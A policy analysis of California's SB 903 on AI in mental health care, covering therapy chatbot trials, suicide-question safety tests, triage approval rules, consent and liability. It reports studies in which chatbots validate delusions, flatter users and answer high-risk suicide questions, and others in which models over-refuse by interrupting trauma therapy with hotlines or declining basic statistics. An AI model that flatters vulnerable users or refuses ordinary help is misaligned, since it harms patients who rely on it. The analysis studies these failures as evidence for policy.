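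The second experiment is closer to therapy. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages from imaginary patients, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behavior. In one message, someone has just lost a job and asks which bridges in New York are tall. The models replied appropriately at most 80% of the time on average, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists.

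The models handled delusions worst. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded to them appropriately only about 45% of the time, even though the researchers had given the models instructions based on clinical guidelines. When a patient claimed to be dead, no model said otherwise. These results support the family therapists' warning that chatbots validate people when a therapist would challenge them.

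The researchers also tried the same messages on five commercial chatbots, including characters called "Therapist" on Character.AI and in OpenAI's GPT Store. These are probably the closest match to the products that SB 903's ban would have covered. The five replied appropriately about half the time, and Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, did so about 40% of the time. But each chatbot answered only ten messages, so one reply changed its score by ten percentage points. The researchers left out apps they could not confirm used a language model, so the results do not apply to scripted apps.

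#### Questions about suicide

In 2025, RAND researchers tested whether general-purpose chatbots answer dangerous questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians had rated 30 questions by how much harm a direct answer could do. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a question in the highest risk category. The chatbots did not distinguish well among intermediate risk levels.

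In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put the same questions to newer versions of those three chatbots, along with Grok and Llama. They asked each question 100 times in the consumer app and 100 times through developer access, the connection that other companies use to build products on a model. Direct answers were much more common through developer access:

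| Risk of a direct answer, as clinicians rated it | Consumer apps | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |

The difference matters for SB 903 because a company can build an "AI therapist" on one of these models without the consumer app's protections. Claude directly answered none of the very-high-risk questions in its own app but nearly half of them through developer access. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, with 35 direct answers out of 600 in the app and one through developer access. The researchers tested the models without added instructions, so a finished product with its own safeguards would probably fall in between.

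A direct answer is also an imperfect measure of harm. Some of the high-risk questions are about facts found in public health statistics, and about two-thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a referral to a crisis line or a professional. Refusing can be harmful too. When the message came from someone with suicidal thoughts who wanted advice, Grok's consumer app never gave a direct answer, while the other four did at least 90% of the time.

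The 2025 and 2026 results do not establish that chatbots have become more dangerous, because the later test covered more companies' models and added developer access. Both tests also used single questions, so they would miss a failure over several months like the one the Raine lawsuit alleges. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was still working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

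The sponsors claimed that AI tools cannot reliably identify a crisis, but the evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a test in which three 2024 models judged how appropriate various replies to suicidal people were. ChatGPT did about as well as counselors with a master's degree, Claude did better than trained professionals, and Gemini performed like untrained school staff. All three were more lenient than the experts. Other studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that models underestimated the risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute ones. Recognizing a good reply on a test is also easier than giving one to someone who hides their intentions.

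#### Whether newer models are safer

OpenAI reported that clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers from ChatGPT after its October 2025 update than from GPT-4o, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. OpenAI both set the standard for a good answer and published the results.

Other studies have not found steady progress. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and found that they did not differ in empathy and that the older GPT-4o gave the safest advice. Digital Today's *Can AI replace mental health specialists?* reported on a study by researchers in New York and London, which found that several major models could amplify delusions, paranoia and suicidal impulses, and that Grok 4.1 Fast did worst.

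A test by the maker of a therapy chatbot also found that newer models could do worse. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave several models prompts about suicide and self-harm that invite a harmful answer. GPT-5 responded harmfully to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44%, GPT-5.2 to 29% and the therapy chatbot, Ash, to 0.4%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

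The same researchers examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They found three, all about self-injury, in which Ash did not offer crisis resources. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six.

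Real conversations are better evidence than invented prompts, and few companies publish anything comparable. But the audit measured whether Ash gave out a crisis line, and users may have needed more than that. Ash had a low rate of harmful answers, but it was also very cautious. It directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk RAND questions, which include basic statistics, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them.

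Too much caution can interfere with treatment. In some trauma therapy, patients revisit a painful memory in a controlled way. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes models that interrupted such an exercise with crisis hotlines because they treated the memory as a present emergency or reacted to the patient's distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked on the patient without breaking off the exercise. Some AI judges in the study scored the interruptions as good safety behavior, which suggests a simple safety test could favor the wrong reply.

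### What clinicians and the public think

The Assembly committee's staff cited a survey of psychiatrists and counselors as evidence of risk. More than 90% feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal, interrupt healthy grieving, and worsen delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. Half the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counselors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall, while fewer than a quarter thought AI might improve it.

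The staff took these figures from a February 2026 NBC New York story. Their analysis does not give the number of respondents or the selection method. If participation was voluntary, the most worried clinicians may have been the most likely to respond. The percentages may still be representative, but lawmakers cannot tell from the analysis.

An April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association is better documented. The association emailed a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists and got 1,242 responses, which it reported as a 6.3% completion rate. Random selection helps, but with so few responses the same problem could remain. Of the psychologists who responded, 24% expected that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals.

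More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help, though many are unsure, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*.

Surveys like these measure what people believe or expect. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow chatbot users and similar non-users over time and compare their rates of hospital visits, suicide attempts or worsening symptoms. Clinicians have relevant experience, but they mostly see people already in treatment, so they are unlikely to meet someone who felt better after talking to ChatGPT and never sought therapy, or someone who got worse and told nobody. They may also have read about the lawsuits, and they have a professional stake in the answer.

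About 92% of the young people in the November 2025 survey who had sought advice from a chatbot said the advice was somewhat or very helpful. RAND warned that this might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. For example, someone may well rate a conversation as helpful after a chatbot confirms their delusion.

### What the evidence means for a ban

For people who cannot get a therapist, the relevant comparison is often between a chatbot and no care. McBain and colleagues cite a federal survey in which 40% of adolescents with a recent major depressive episode had received no mental health care. Most of the trials made roughly this comparison, and suggest that a therapy chatbot can relieve depression somewhat over a few weeks. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users had no other treatment at the time, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can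 provide ‘gold-standard’ care*.

Safety tests instead compare chatbots with a good therapist. A therapist who replied inappropriately one time in five should not be treating patients. A chatbot with that record might still be better than nothing for someone with mild depression, but it could easily be worse than nothing for someone with delusions or a plan for suicide. The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The Woebot, Therabot and ChatMind trials studied college students or other adults, while several of the lawsuits concern teenagers. Evidence of benefit is therefore missing for the people the ban's supporters most wanted to protect.

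This would be a reason for stricter rules for minors and people in crisis, but SB 903's ban did not distinguish between users, or between chatbots with a successful trial and untested ones. Therabot and Noni would have faced the same rule on advertising, despite very different evidence. The research supports requirements for testing and supervision more than it supports a rule that depends on what a company calls its product.

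If companies could no longer advertise chatbot therapy, some people might look for a human therapist, and others might turn to ChatGPT, which the ban would have left available. The ChatMind trial suggests that people who switched to ChatGPT might lose little of the short-term benefit, while the Ash study suggests that they might see more harmful replies. None of these studies followed people after a state restricted AI therapy, as Illinois did in 2025, so the net effect of a ban is unknown.

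The sponsors' argument about deception depends less on these findings, because a company that sells an untested chatbot as a therapist is making a claim it cannot support, whether or not the chatbot later harms anyone. But the studies did not test whether the word "therapist" makes users trust a chatbot more or put off seeking other care. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence for or against a ban on advertising.

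## AI in intake and triage: access to care against clinical review

By August 2026, opponents of SB 903 objected mostly to its rules on triage, when a clinic or health plan decides how soon to see a new patient and what care to offer. They spent little effort defending chatbots sold as therapists. CalMatters reported that the opposition had focused largely on AI in formal clinical settings. Technology companies, hospitals and physicians argued that the bill would delay patients' care. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), one of the bill's sponsors, replied that clinics were already using AI to sort patients without safeguards.

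### From a ban to a requirement for approval

The June text did not let AI "assess an individual's health concerns or symptoms" to determine how urgently the person needed psychotherapy, or what kind or level they needed, even if a clinician approved. A California Senate committee analysis lists the same ban in the spring version, so the ban had been in the bill for months before the Assembly debated it.

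The ban on using AI for triage, in the text before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, didn't match how supporters described the bill. In a letter that committee staff quoted for the 1 July hearing, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations wrote that the bill "does not prohibit the use of AI" and only keeps a human in charge of it. Senator Steve Padilla's office had quoted him as saying that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself", which also suggests supervision more than a ban.

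The July amendments made the bill's text match these descriptions. They replaced the long clause with "perform triage or screening", a term the bill already defined in almost the same words, and barred AI from doing this only "without review and approval by a licensed professional". The change was substantial for triage, although the committee's staff called the amendments clarifying. AI could now assess how urgently a patient needed care as long as a clinician reviewed and approved the result.

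The July text still had a possible contradiction. Another section let clinics use AI "only" for administrative and supplementary support, and triage is not clearly either, so a cautious hospital lawyer could have concluded that AI triage remained illegal even with a clinician's approval. Lawmakers fixed this by adding "except as otherwise provided" and a reference to the section on review and approval, according to GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text.

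The July amendments made the rules stricter for one group of products, FDA-cleared tools. They removed the June text's broad exemption for these products, so a cleared tool needed a clinician's approval like any other triage tool.

### One questionnaire under three versions

Suppose a woman fills in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question form about depression symptoms, on a clinic's website at 11 p.m. on a Friday. She scores 16 out of 27, which clinicians usually label moderately severe. The clinic's AI software proposes a video appointment with a therapist within a week, rather than the group class it suggests to people with lower scores. The table shows what each version of the bill would have let the software do.

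| What the software does | June text | July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the questions and adds up the score | Unclear | Unclear without approval | Allowed, if it sends the result to a licensed professional |
| Proposes an appointment type based on her answers | Not allowed, even with approval | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
| Books an appointment that does not depend on her answers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

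Under the June text, a clinician would have had to read the answers and choose the appointment without the software's suggestion. It was doubtful whether AI could even add up the score, because the bill required approval for "assessment results" and banned AI from assessing symptoms for triage at all.

The July text would have let the software prepare its proposal on Friday night but required a licensed professional to approve it. The bill did not define "review and approval". A clinic might have argued that a psychologist could approve the software's rules once, in advance, and then let it run. That reading is hard to reconcile with the August amendments, which list tasks that do not need "prior review and approval". The list would be largely unnecessary if one approval of the software were enough.

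The enrolled text would have let the software ask the questions, score the answers by the form's standard rules and send the result to a clinician, all on Friday night. The software could not have used the answers or the score to assess the patient's condition or decide how urgently she needed care, so the proposal that she see a therapist within a week would still have needed approval. But she could have left the website with an appointment, because the software could have booked a standard first visit, or one she picked herself, as long as it did not choose the visit based on her symptoms. A clinician could have changed the booking after reading her answers.

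Patients would have had to wait between completing the questionnaire and having it reviewed. At a clinic with no weekend staff, someone who completed it on Friday night would have waited until Monday morning. This delay hardly matters to someone who will wait several weeks for a therapist anyway. It matters more to someone who would have accepted a specific offer of care on Friday night but has lost her nerve by Monday, and most to someone in danger.

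The last question on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm. The enrolled text let AI recommend that a person who expresses serious concerns talk to a licensed professional, but it did not mention crisis lines or urgent alerts to staff. If a patient reported having such thoughts nearly every day, software that moved her form to the top of a clinician's list would seem to be using her answers to "inform" a decision about urgency. Read literally, the text would have required a clinician's approval before the software could do this.

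A licensing board probably would not have punished a clinic for such an alert, and the boards could have written regulations to allow it. A clinic could also have shown a crisis number to every patient, whatever they answered. Still, this is a worse flaw than the delay to routine appointments, and a short exemption for emergencies would have fixed it.

The choice of reviewers was also odd. A social work intern could have approved the proposal, but apparently a registered nurse without psychiatric qualifications could not. A family doctor apparently could not either, unless she spent much of her time on psychiatry or her patients reasonably believed that she did. Many people first fill in a depression questionnaire in a family doctor's office. If the doctor's software suggested a referral to therapy, the bill seemed to require a mental health professional to approve it, although the doctor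 could have made the same referral without AI. The medical and hospital associations did not raise this point in their letter of 9 June, in which they thanked Padilla for tightening the language about which clinicians the bill covered.

### The argument about access

Robert Boykin, the California director of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told CalMatters in an emailed statement that every county in California had a shortage of behavioral health workers and that SB 903 "still puts a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. The July amendments had already replaced the ban on AI triage with an approval requirement, so he was objecting to that requirement. He made the statement before the August amendments exempted questionnaires and booking from prior approval.

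The medical and hospital associations wrote their letter one day after the June amendments. They said the bill would restrict "screening and scheduling tools that help direct patients to the right care". They were right about screening, which the June text banned AI from doing. Their claim about scheduling was weaker, because the same text listed scheduling as administrative support. A scheduling tool risked restriction only if it used the patient's symptoms to choose the appointment.

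The associations also asked Padilla to distinguish tools that support a clinician's judgment from tools that replace it. The July amendments nearly did this, but the Medical Board of California repeated the objection almost word for word in its August analysis of the July text. Either the associations also thought mandatory approval was excessive, or the board's staff had summarized an old letter. Both associations were still listed as opponents after the bill passed. Telehealth companies objected more broadly and wanted clinicians to choose their own tools.

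#### What a shortage of clinicians implies

Both sides agreed that California has too few mental health providers, but they described the shortage differently. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla said nearly one-third of residents live in areas with too few providers for the number of patients. Boykin's claim about every county sounds much worse, but both can be true. A county may be short of staff overall and still have cities with enough therapists, or it may have fewer staff than it needs without falling below the ratio that Padilla's office had in mind.

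The shortage supports the access argument less directly than Boykin suggested. If a clinic's therapists are fully booked for six weeks, a patient who finishes intake in five minutes joins the same six-week queue as one who finishes in three days. Faster intake helps if it frees clinicians' time for treatment, fills appointments that would otherwise go unused, or directs people with mild symptoms to help that doesn't require a therapist.

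How much clinician time AI triage under SB 903 would save or add depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a clinic receives 100 requests for care a week, and a clinician spends half an hour on the telephone with each person, or 50 hours in all. If AI proposes an appointment for each person and a clinician spends three minutes checking it, the clinic spends 5 hours, or about five therapy sessions. That is 45 hours less than the telephone calls take, but 5 hours more than with software that nobody checks. Opponents who talk about a bottleneck are making the comparison with unchecked software, while a clinic that still does intake by telephone would care more about the comparison with calls.

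But three minutes may not be enough to catch a mistake. A clinician who approves a hundred proposals in a row could easily start accepting them out of habit, and the bill set no minimum standard for a review. A careful review might take fifteen minutes, which would raise the clinic's total review time to 25 hours. Supporters did not explain how thorough reviews should be, though both the rule's burden on clinics and its benefit to patients depend on that.

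Existing law would have kept some of the cost down. According to the Medical Board's analysis, a physician need not see a patient in person or talk to them in real time before diagnosing them or deciding on treatment, if the standard of care allows it. SB 903 did not add a requirement to speak to the patient, so a psychiatrist could have read the questionnaire at home on Saturday morning and approved the appointment. A large health system could have paid someone to do this every night, but a practice with two therapists probably could not.

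#### Evidence on speed and errors

The associations' letter includes no figures on waiting times or missed appointments, and neither does the part of Boykin's statement that CalMatters published. To test their claim, a clinic would need to compare patients who went through AI intake with similar patients who did not, measuring the time to the first treatment session and how many people attended it. The time taken to finish the intake form would show little, since any online form is faster than waiting for a telephone call.

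Language models have had mixed results in judging suicide risk, which is a reason for caution about errors. Some models underestimated the most acute cases and overestimated the least acute ones. In triage, this would be close to the worst pattern of errors, because the people in most danger would wait while others took the urgent appointments. But many intake tools only score a form, without using a language model. This avoids errors in interpreting a patient's sentences, but scoring cannot detect when a patient ticks "not at all" because she is afraid of what the clinic will do with an honest answer.

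A tired receptionist or a nurse with a long list of calls may also misjudge a patient, so the number of AI errors matters less than whether AI and a reviewing clinician together make fewer errors than the clinic's current system. Neither the letters that committee staff quoted nor the statements to CalMatters included that comparison.

Complaints to regulators don't settle the matter either. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences described three complaints about AI, none of which involved intake. Patients can complain about AI in triage only if they know it was used, and someone whom software sent to a group class instead of a therapist may assume the clinic had nothing else to offer.

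Szoke, Pridgen and Held, in an article that the Medical Board quotes, suggested a different approach, in which evidence, safety, fidelity to established treatment and compliance with the law would determine which tools belong in clinical care. They also found that the Illinois law Padilla used as his model left gray areas, including whether AI may flag patients who seem to be at risk. SB 903 removed part of that uncertainty by naming triage explicitly, but it applied the same rule to every triage tool that used AI. A clinic with years of data showing that its software rarely made mistakes would have needed a clinician's approval as often as a clinic using an untested product.

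### The union's reply and the complaint against Kaiser

NUHW's director of public policy, Benjamin Eichert, told CalMatters that the use of AI in mental health care had "happened fastest" in intake and triage. He said the union had asked for the provisions because clinics were already using AI there "without guardrails". He added that many provider groups advertise their use of AI in triage and that SB 903 would have applied to them. Their advertising would have made it hard for them to argue that their software was not AI.

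Because the tools were already in use, Eichert's argument answers the claim that the bill would block useful innovation, but it does not show that the tools harm patients. NUHW also has an interest in the outcome, because requiring a licensed professional to approve each decision protects its members' work. CalMatters described the bill and the union's complaint against Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan and hospital system, as two ways to restore practitioners' role in work that algorithms increasingly do.

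The complaint concerns Kaiser's "e-visit", an online screening tool for patients who think they may have anxiety or depression. The union says that patients fill in a multiple-choice form and that the tool "automatically and instantaneously" recommends care and refers them based on their answers. It argues that this happens too fast for a licensed professional to have read the answers. The union told state regulators that the practice puts patients at risk and violates state law.

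Kaiser told CalMatters that the e-visit does not rely on AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or judge medical necessity (whether a patient needs a treatment enough for the health plan to cover it). State regulators were investigating the complaint in August.

The union's allegation and Kaiser's response could both be accurate. As CalMatters describes it, the union alleges that an automated algorithm sends patients to different kinds of care with no clinician checking. Kaiser denied using AI for three specific purposes, but it did not say, at least in the part CalMatters published, that a clinician reads patients' answers before they see a recommendation. Kaiser might also not regard a recommendation as a clinical decision.

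The union's inference from the tool's speed is reasonable but limited. If a recommendation appears the moment a patient submits the form, nobody reviewed that patient's answers first. But clinicians may have written the rules the tool follows, and someone may check the answers before the appointment. Eichert acknowledged that the union did not know exactly how the tool worked and called the tool a "black box".

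#### Would SB 903 have covered the tool?

CalMatters reported that this was unclear, and the bill's definition of AI explains much of the doubt. To count as AI, a system had to "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Software that learned from past patients' records which appointment to recommend would qualify. A simple table that offers a therapist to everyone who scores 15 or more probably would not, because a programmer has already decided what each score leads to. A patient sees the same questions and the same instant recommendation in either case, so it matters that Kaiser, as Eichert complained, would not share details of the tool.

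If the union's account is accurate and the e-visit does use AI to produce its recommendations, the enrolled text would have covered it. The exemption for standard questionnaires covered only scoring the answers and sending them to a clinician. To recommend a type of care, Kaiser would have needed a licensed professional's approval first. The triage rule applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity", so it would have covered Kaiser as either a health plan or a provider.

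If the e-visit follows a fixed table, SB 903 would probably not have applied to it, even if no clinician ever looked at the answers. This is a serious weakness in the bill as a response to the complaint, because the danger the union described comes from the missing clinician, and a crude table may send more patients to the wrong care than a good AI model would. Requiring a clinician's approval for all automated triage would have matched the union's concern better, but it would also have covered far more of the software that clinics already use and strengthened the opponents' argument about access.

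The complaint also complicates the union's case for a new law. NUHW told regulators that Kaiser's tool was already illegal. The medical and hospital associations similarly claimed that existing law was sufficient, though they were talking about psychotherapy delivered by AI. If the regulators agree with the union, clinics will know that at least some automated triage needs a licensed professional even without SB 903. If they find that Kaiser broke no law, that would be better evidence that the state needed a bill on triage, though perhaps not one limited to AI.

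### The governor's view and AB 1979

Governor Newsom accepted part of the access argument. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including the requirement for direct approval of "routine screening determinations". The August amendments had already let AI score a standard questionnaire without approval, so his objection mainly applies to the next step, deciding what the score means for the patient's care.

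AB 1979, which Newsom signed, regulates that step more loosely. According to Nonalgorithmic, it bars AI from performing licensed functions on its own and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. The Board of Behavioral Sciences wrote in August that the bill would also stop facilities from using AI to direct unlicensed staff to perform those functions.

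AB 1979 would change things for the woman with the Friday night questionnaire only if choosing her appointment counts as a function that requires a license. In that case, the software could not make the choice alone. If the choice counts as scheduling, the software could book her video appointment at 11 p.m., and the clinic would not need anyone to check whether a week is too long for her to wait.

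## Recording, consent and responsibility for AI tools

SB 903 also covered AI used in ordinary therapy sessions, where it is more likely to take notes than sort patients. Over a quarter of psychiatrists surveyed by the American Psychiatric Association in April 2026 used AI to help with clinical notes, more than used it for any other purpose. The Assembly privacy committee's staff cited the survey and described note-taking programs as "generally accepted as useful tools".

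The bill's sponsors, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations, accepted AI note-taking too. They wrote that therapists could use AI to record or transcribe sessions if the patient knew and agreed. The sponsors and the bill's opponents disagreed much less about note-taking than about triage.

### Notes and emotion detection

An "ambient scribe" listens to a session, picks out the clinically important parts and drafts a note. The therapist edits and signs the note before it enters the patient's record. In an analysis reproduced by CalMatters, staff of the Senate business and professions committee wrote that this help could give therapists more time in sessions and perhaps let them see more patients.

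SB 903 classed note drafting as supplementary support and did not expressly require a therapist to check the draft. But a progress note usually describes the patient's mood, and the bill did not let AI "detect emotions or mental states" without a licensed professional's review and approval. If an AI scribe wrote that a patient seemed hopeless, it had arguably detected a mental state, so the therapist would have had to review and approve that part of the note.

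Earlier versions of the bill banned emotion detection outright, which could have made many AI scribes illegal or forced their makers to remove observations about patients' emotions. The approval rule that replaced the ban in July would also have covered software that analyzes a patient's voice for signs that she is becoming depressed. The bill set no accuracy standard for such software.

Therapists may not be ready to check these tools well. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla reported that in an American Psychiatric Association survey, 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. SB 903 relied on review by clinicians but did not require training for it.

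### What counted as consent

Before AI could record or transcribe a session, the provider had to tell the patient the tool's specific purpose. A clinic that wanted to transcribe sessions and also analyze patients' moods would presumably have had to disclose both purposes.

The patient then had to agree through a "clear, explicit affirmative act". Saying yes or signing a form would count, but accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up window or muting a video would not. Agreement that a provider obtained by deception would also be invalid.

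Patients could withdraw consent later, but the bill did not require the provider to delete existing recordings. It also did not address couples therapy, where one partner might consent and the other refuse.

A patient who refused consent did not "surrender any of their rights to care". A health plan, for example, could not have used a member's objection to an AI scribe to deny her therapy she was entitled to. But the clause only preserved existing rights, so a therapist in private practice, who can usually choose her clients, might have argued that she could turn away a new client who refused.

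#### Did AI triage need consent?

The final text did not require consent for AI triage itself, although several summaries suggest that it did. CalMatters reported that providers would need a patient's permission to use AI for triage, and NUHW (2026) wrote that they would need permission to screen a patient with AI. The bill's official digest makes the same claim.

The operative wording in GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text is narrower. It required consent to "record or transcribe" therapy sessions, other therapeutic communications, or "triage or screening". A clinic would have needed consent for AI to transcribe an intake call. If AI only read a completed questionnaire and proposed an appointment, a clinician would have had to approve the proposal, but SB 903 would not have required anyone to tell the patient about the AI.

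Another California law, AB 3030 of 2024, might not have filled this gap. It requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

#### Spoken or written

The April amendments dropped the written notice and separate consent form that Reed Smith had described in the original bill. In a letter quoted in the Senate privacy committee's analysis, the state's medical and hospital associations thanked Padilla for addressing their concerns about consent but still warned that disclosure and documentation requirements would take time away from patients and add to burnout. The final consent rule looks like a small burden by comparison, since a short conversation and a line in the patient's record could satisfy it.

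### What the Board of Behavioral Sciences asked for

The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which would have had to enforce SB 903 against the therapists it licenses, voted on 8 May to support the bill if Padilla amended it. Its main requests were about whether therapists could understand the rules and whether the board could prove a violation.

| What the board asked for in May | Its reason | Result in the enrolled text |
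|---|---|---|
| Count educational psychologists and social work interns as licensed professionals | The April definition left them out | Added |
| State directly which uses of AI are allowed | Readers had to work it out from several definitions | Rewritten in July |
| Clarify whether consent covers more than recording | The April text was ambiguous | Clarified: only recording and transcribing |
| Require review when AI analyzes patient data, and consider it for other supporting tasks | "Subject to review" was unclear | Required for data analysis only |
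| Explain which board handles unclear cases | Several boards license therapists | The director of the Department of Consumer Affairs decides |
| Require written consent | Spoken consent is harder to verify | Not adopted |

The board wanted written consent mainly as evidence. It had received a complaint from someone who had refused to let a therapist use AI for notes and said the therapist used it anyway. If the therapist claimed that the client had agreed verbally, the only record might be the therapist's own. A signed form would give an investigator better evidence, although it would be inconvenient in a telephone session.

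Even a requirement for written consent might not have helped this client. SB 903 did not require consent if the therapist typed a summary from memory and asked AI to turn it into a note, because the AI recorded nothing.

Another complaint was about a therapist who used AI to guide what they said to a client during a session. The bill would probably have allowed this if the therapist considered each suggestion before using it, because the therapist was the licensed professional who had to approve it. The client would have had a right to refuse only if the AI was recording or transcribing the conversation.

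The board still listed its position as "support if amended" in August, before the last amendments resolved its question about jurisdiction. It does not appear among the supporters on the Senate's final list. The California Board of Psychology, which licenses psychologists, was more enthusiastic. It told senators in the spring that the bill gave psychologists "clear, practical requirements" on disclosure and consent.

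### Session records and model training

A recording reveals more than a therapist's notes. A therapist might write that a patient discussed problems in his marriage, while the recording would contain his wife's name and everything he said about her. If a company trains a model on that recording and the patient later withdraws consent, the company may be unable to remove what the model has learned.

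Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, supported the bill, but the committee analyses list its name without quoting its reasons. The Senate privacy committee's analysis does quote a 2025 research article by Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues. They reported that many studies raise concerns about security, privacy and confidentiality, and others about how AI should handle a patient's disclosure of a crime.

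The April text banned sharing or storing therapy data, or training AI on it, even if the patient agreed. The ban was also unworkable because the word "storing", read literally, would have stopped a software company from keeping a clinic's electronic records.

In June, Padilla limited the ban to conduct that already broke other laws, which solved the storage problem but removed the separate ban on training. He could have allowed storage for the patient's care and still prohibited training without the patient's explicit consent. Under the final wording, a company that wanted to train a model on session transcripts with the names removed would have had to check other privacy laws, because SB 903 added no clear rule.

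California's medical privacy act restricts who can obtain information about outpatient psychotherapy, and a violation that causes a patient economic loss or personal injury is a misdemeanor. SB 903's reference to that act might have reminded therapists to be careful, including one who, according to another complaint to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. Sharing that information was a privacy problem regardless of SB 903.

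### Who was responsible for a tool

The bill at first divided responsibility largely by who had chosen the tool. Therapists were responsible for tools they picked themselves, and employers for the lawful deployment of tools they required or authorized. Padilla changed this division twice in the summer.

| Version | Tool the therapist chose independently | Tool the employer required or authorized |
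|---|---|---|
| April and June | The therapist is responsible for legal compliance and clinically appropriate use | The employer is responsible for lawful deployment and instructions; the therapist for clinically appropriate use |
| July | The therapist is responsible for lawful and appropriate use, including by people they supervise | The employer's duties stay the same; the therapist is now also responsible for lawful use, including by people they supervise |
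| Enrolled | Same as July | Same as July, but boards cannot discipline a therapist for some violations caused by a required tool |

The Assembly privacy committee's staff said the July change was meant to make people responsible for their own conduct and for those they supervise. The change also exposed employed therapists to more risk. Suppose a hospital requires its therapists to use an AI scribe that sends emotion scores straight to a patient's file, and they cannot turn this feature off or review the scores first. The June text made the hospital responsible for deploying the tool legally. Under the July text, a therapist who used the tool might also have broken the law, but she might have lost her job if she refused.

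In August, lawmakers added a protection from discipline that would have helped therapists in this position, but only if the violation came "solely" from a part of the tool they could not control and their employer had "expressly or effectively required" them to use the tool. A therapist who could have corrected a false note but never read it would probably not have qualified.

The word "effectively" matters because an employer can make a tool necessary without ordering anyone to use it. A clinic might call its AI scribe optional but schedule so many patients that nobody could finish their notes without it. A therapist there would have had a good argument that the clinic effectively required the tool. The protection did not apply if the clinic merely permitted it.

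For a union, this protection meant members would not risk their licenses because of software management had bought. But employers were responsible even for tools they only authorized, so a hospital that let therapists choose their own note-taking apps would have had reason to check each app or forbid them all.

Enforcement of the employers' duties was less certain. The Board of Behavioral Sciences told lawmakers that it was unclear who had jurisdiction over employers or what resources enforcement would need. If the Department of Consumer Affairs assigned a case to a board that did not license the employer, the board could not threaten to suspend the employer's license. It could seek an injunction, but the Medical Board might not be able to absorb the cost, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis. The final bill might therefore have protected therapists from punishment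 without making their employers likely to face any.

### Protecting therapists' jobs

Padilla and the health workers' union openly argued that the bill would protect human therapists' work. Padilla told several committees that AI was "not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists" because it lacks empathy, lived experience and ethical judgment, presenting job protection as a benefit to patients. Assembly staff made the same connection more cautiously, reporting concerns that AI could displace medical professionals and harm both the workforce and patients.

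The union had already made AI an issue in its contract dispute with Kaiser Permanente. About 2,400 of its members in Northern California held a one-day strike in March, partly over AI, according to NUHW. Futurism's *Human Touch* quoted Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist, as saying there was "fear around AI replacing jobs". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kaiser did not use AI for therapy at the time, but that the union feared it would once the technology improved. Kaiser called the union's claims false and said AI would not replace human assessment.

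The dispute was still going on when SB 903 passed. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026) describes a San Francisco resolution against three parts of Kaiser's contract proposal. One would let Kaiser outsource care, which the union said could lead to layoffs. Another would let Kaiser refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. Kaiser replied that it does not use AI to replace licensed clinicians.

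The opponents whom committee staff and CalMatters quoted did not use the jobs argument to accuse the sponsors of protecting their own incomes. TechNet came closest when it complained of a "clinician bottleneck", but it was objecting to delays for patients. The accusation would have been awkward for the medical association, which also represents clinicians and had itself argued that AI should not replace their judgment.

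The approval requirement would have given the accusation some basis, but therapists have no shortage of patients. Senate business committee staff cited an American Psychological Association figure that 60% of psychologists could not accept new patients. The more immediate risk may be to working conditions. Futurism reported that Kaiser's therapists felt pressure to use AI to write notes faster so they could see more patients per shift.

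SB 903 would have done little about that pressure. It set no limits on caseloads or layoffs, and it expressly allowed AI tools that "enhance clinical capacity". Senate staff had listed scheduling more patients as a benefit of AI scribes, but a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward complained that managers "just want us to be seeing people back to back".

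## Direct contact between AI and patients, and the innovation argument

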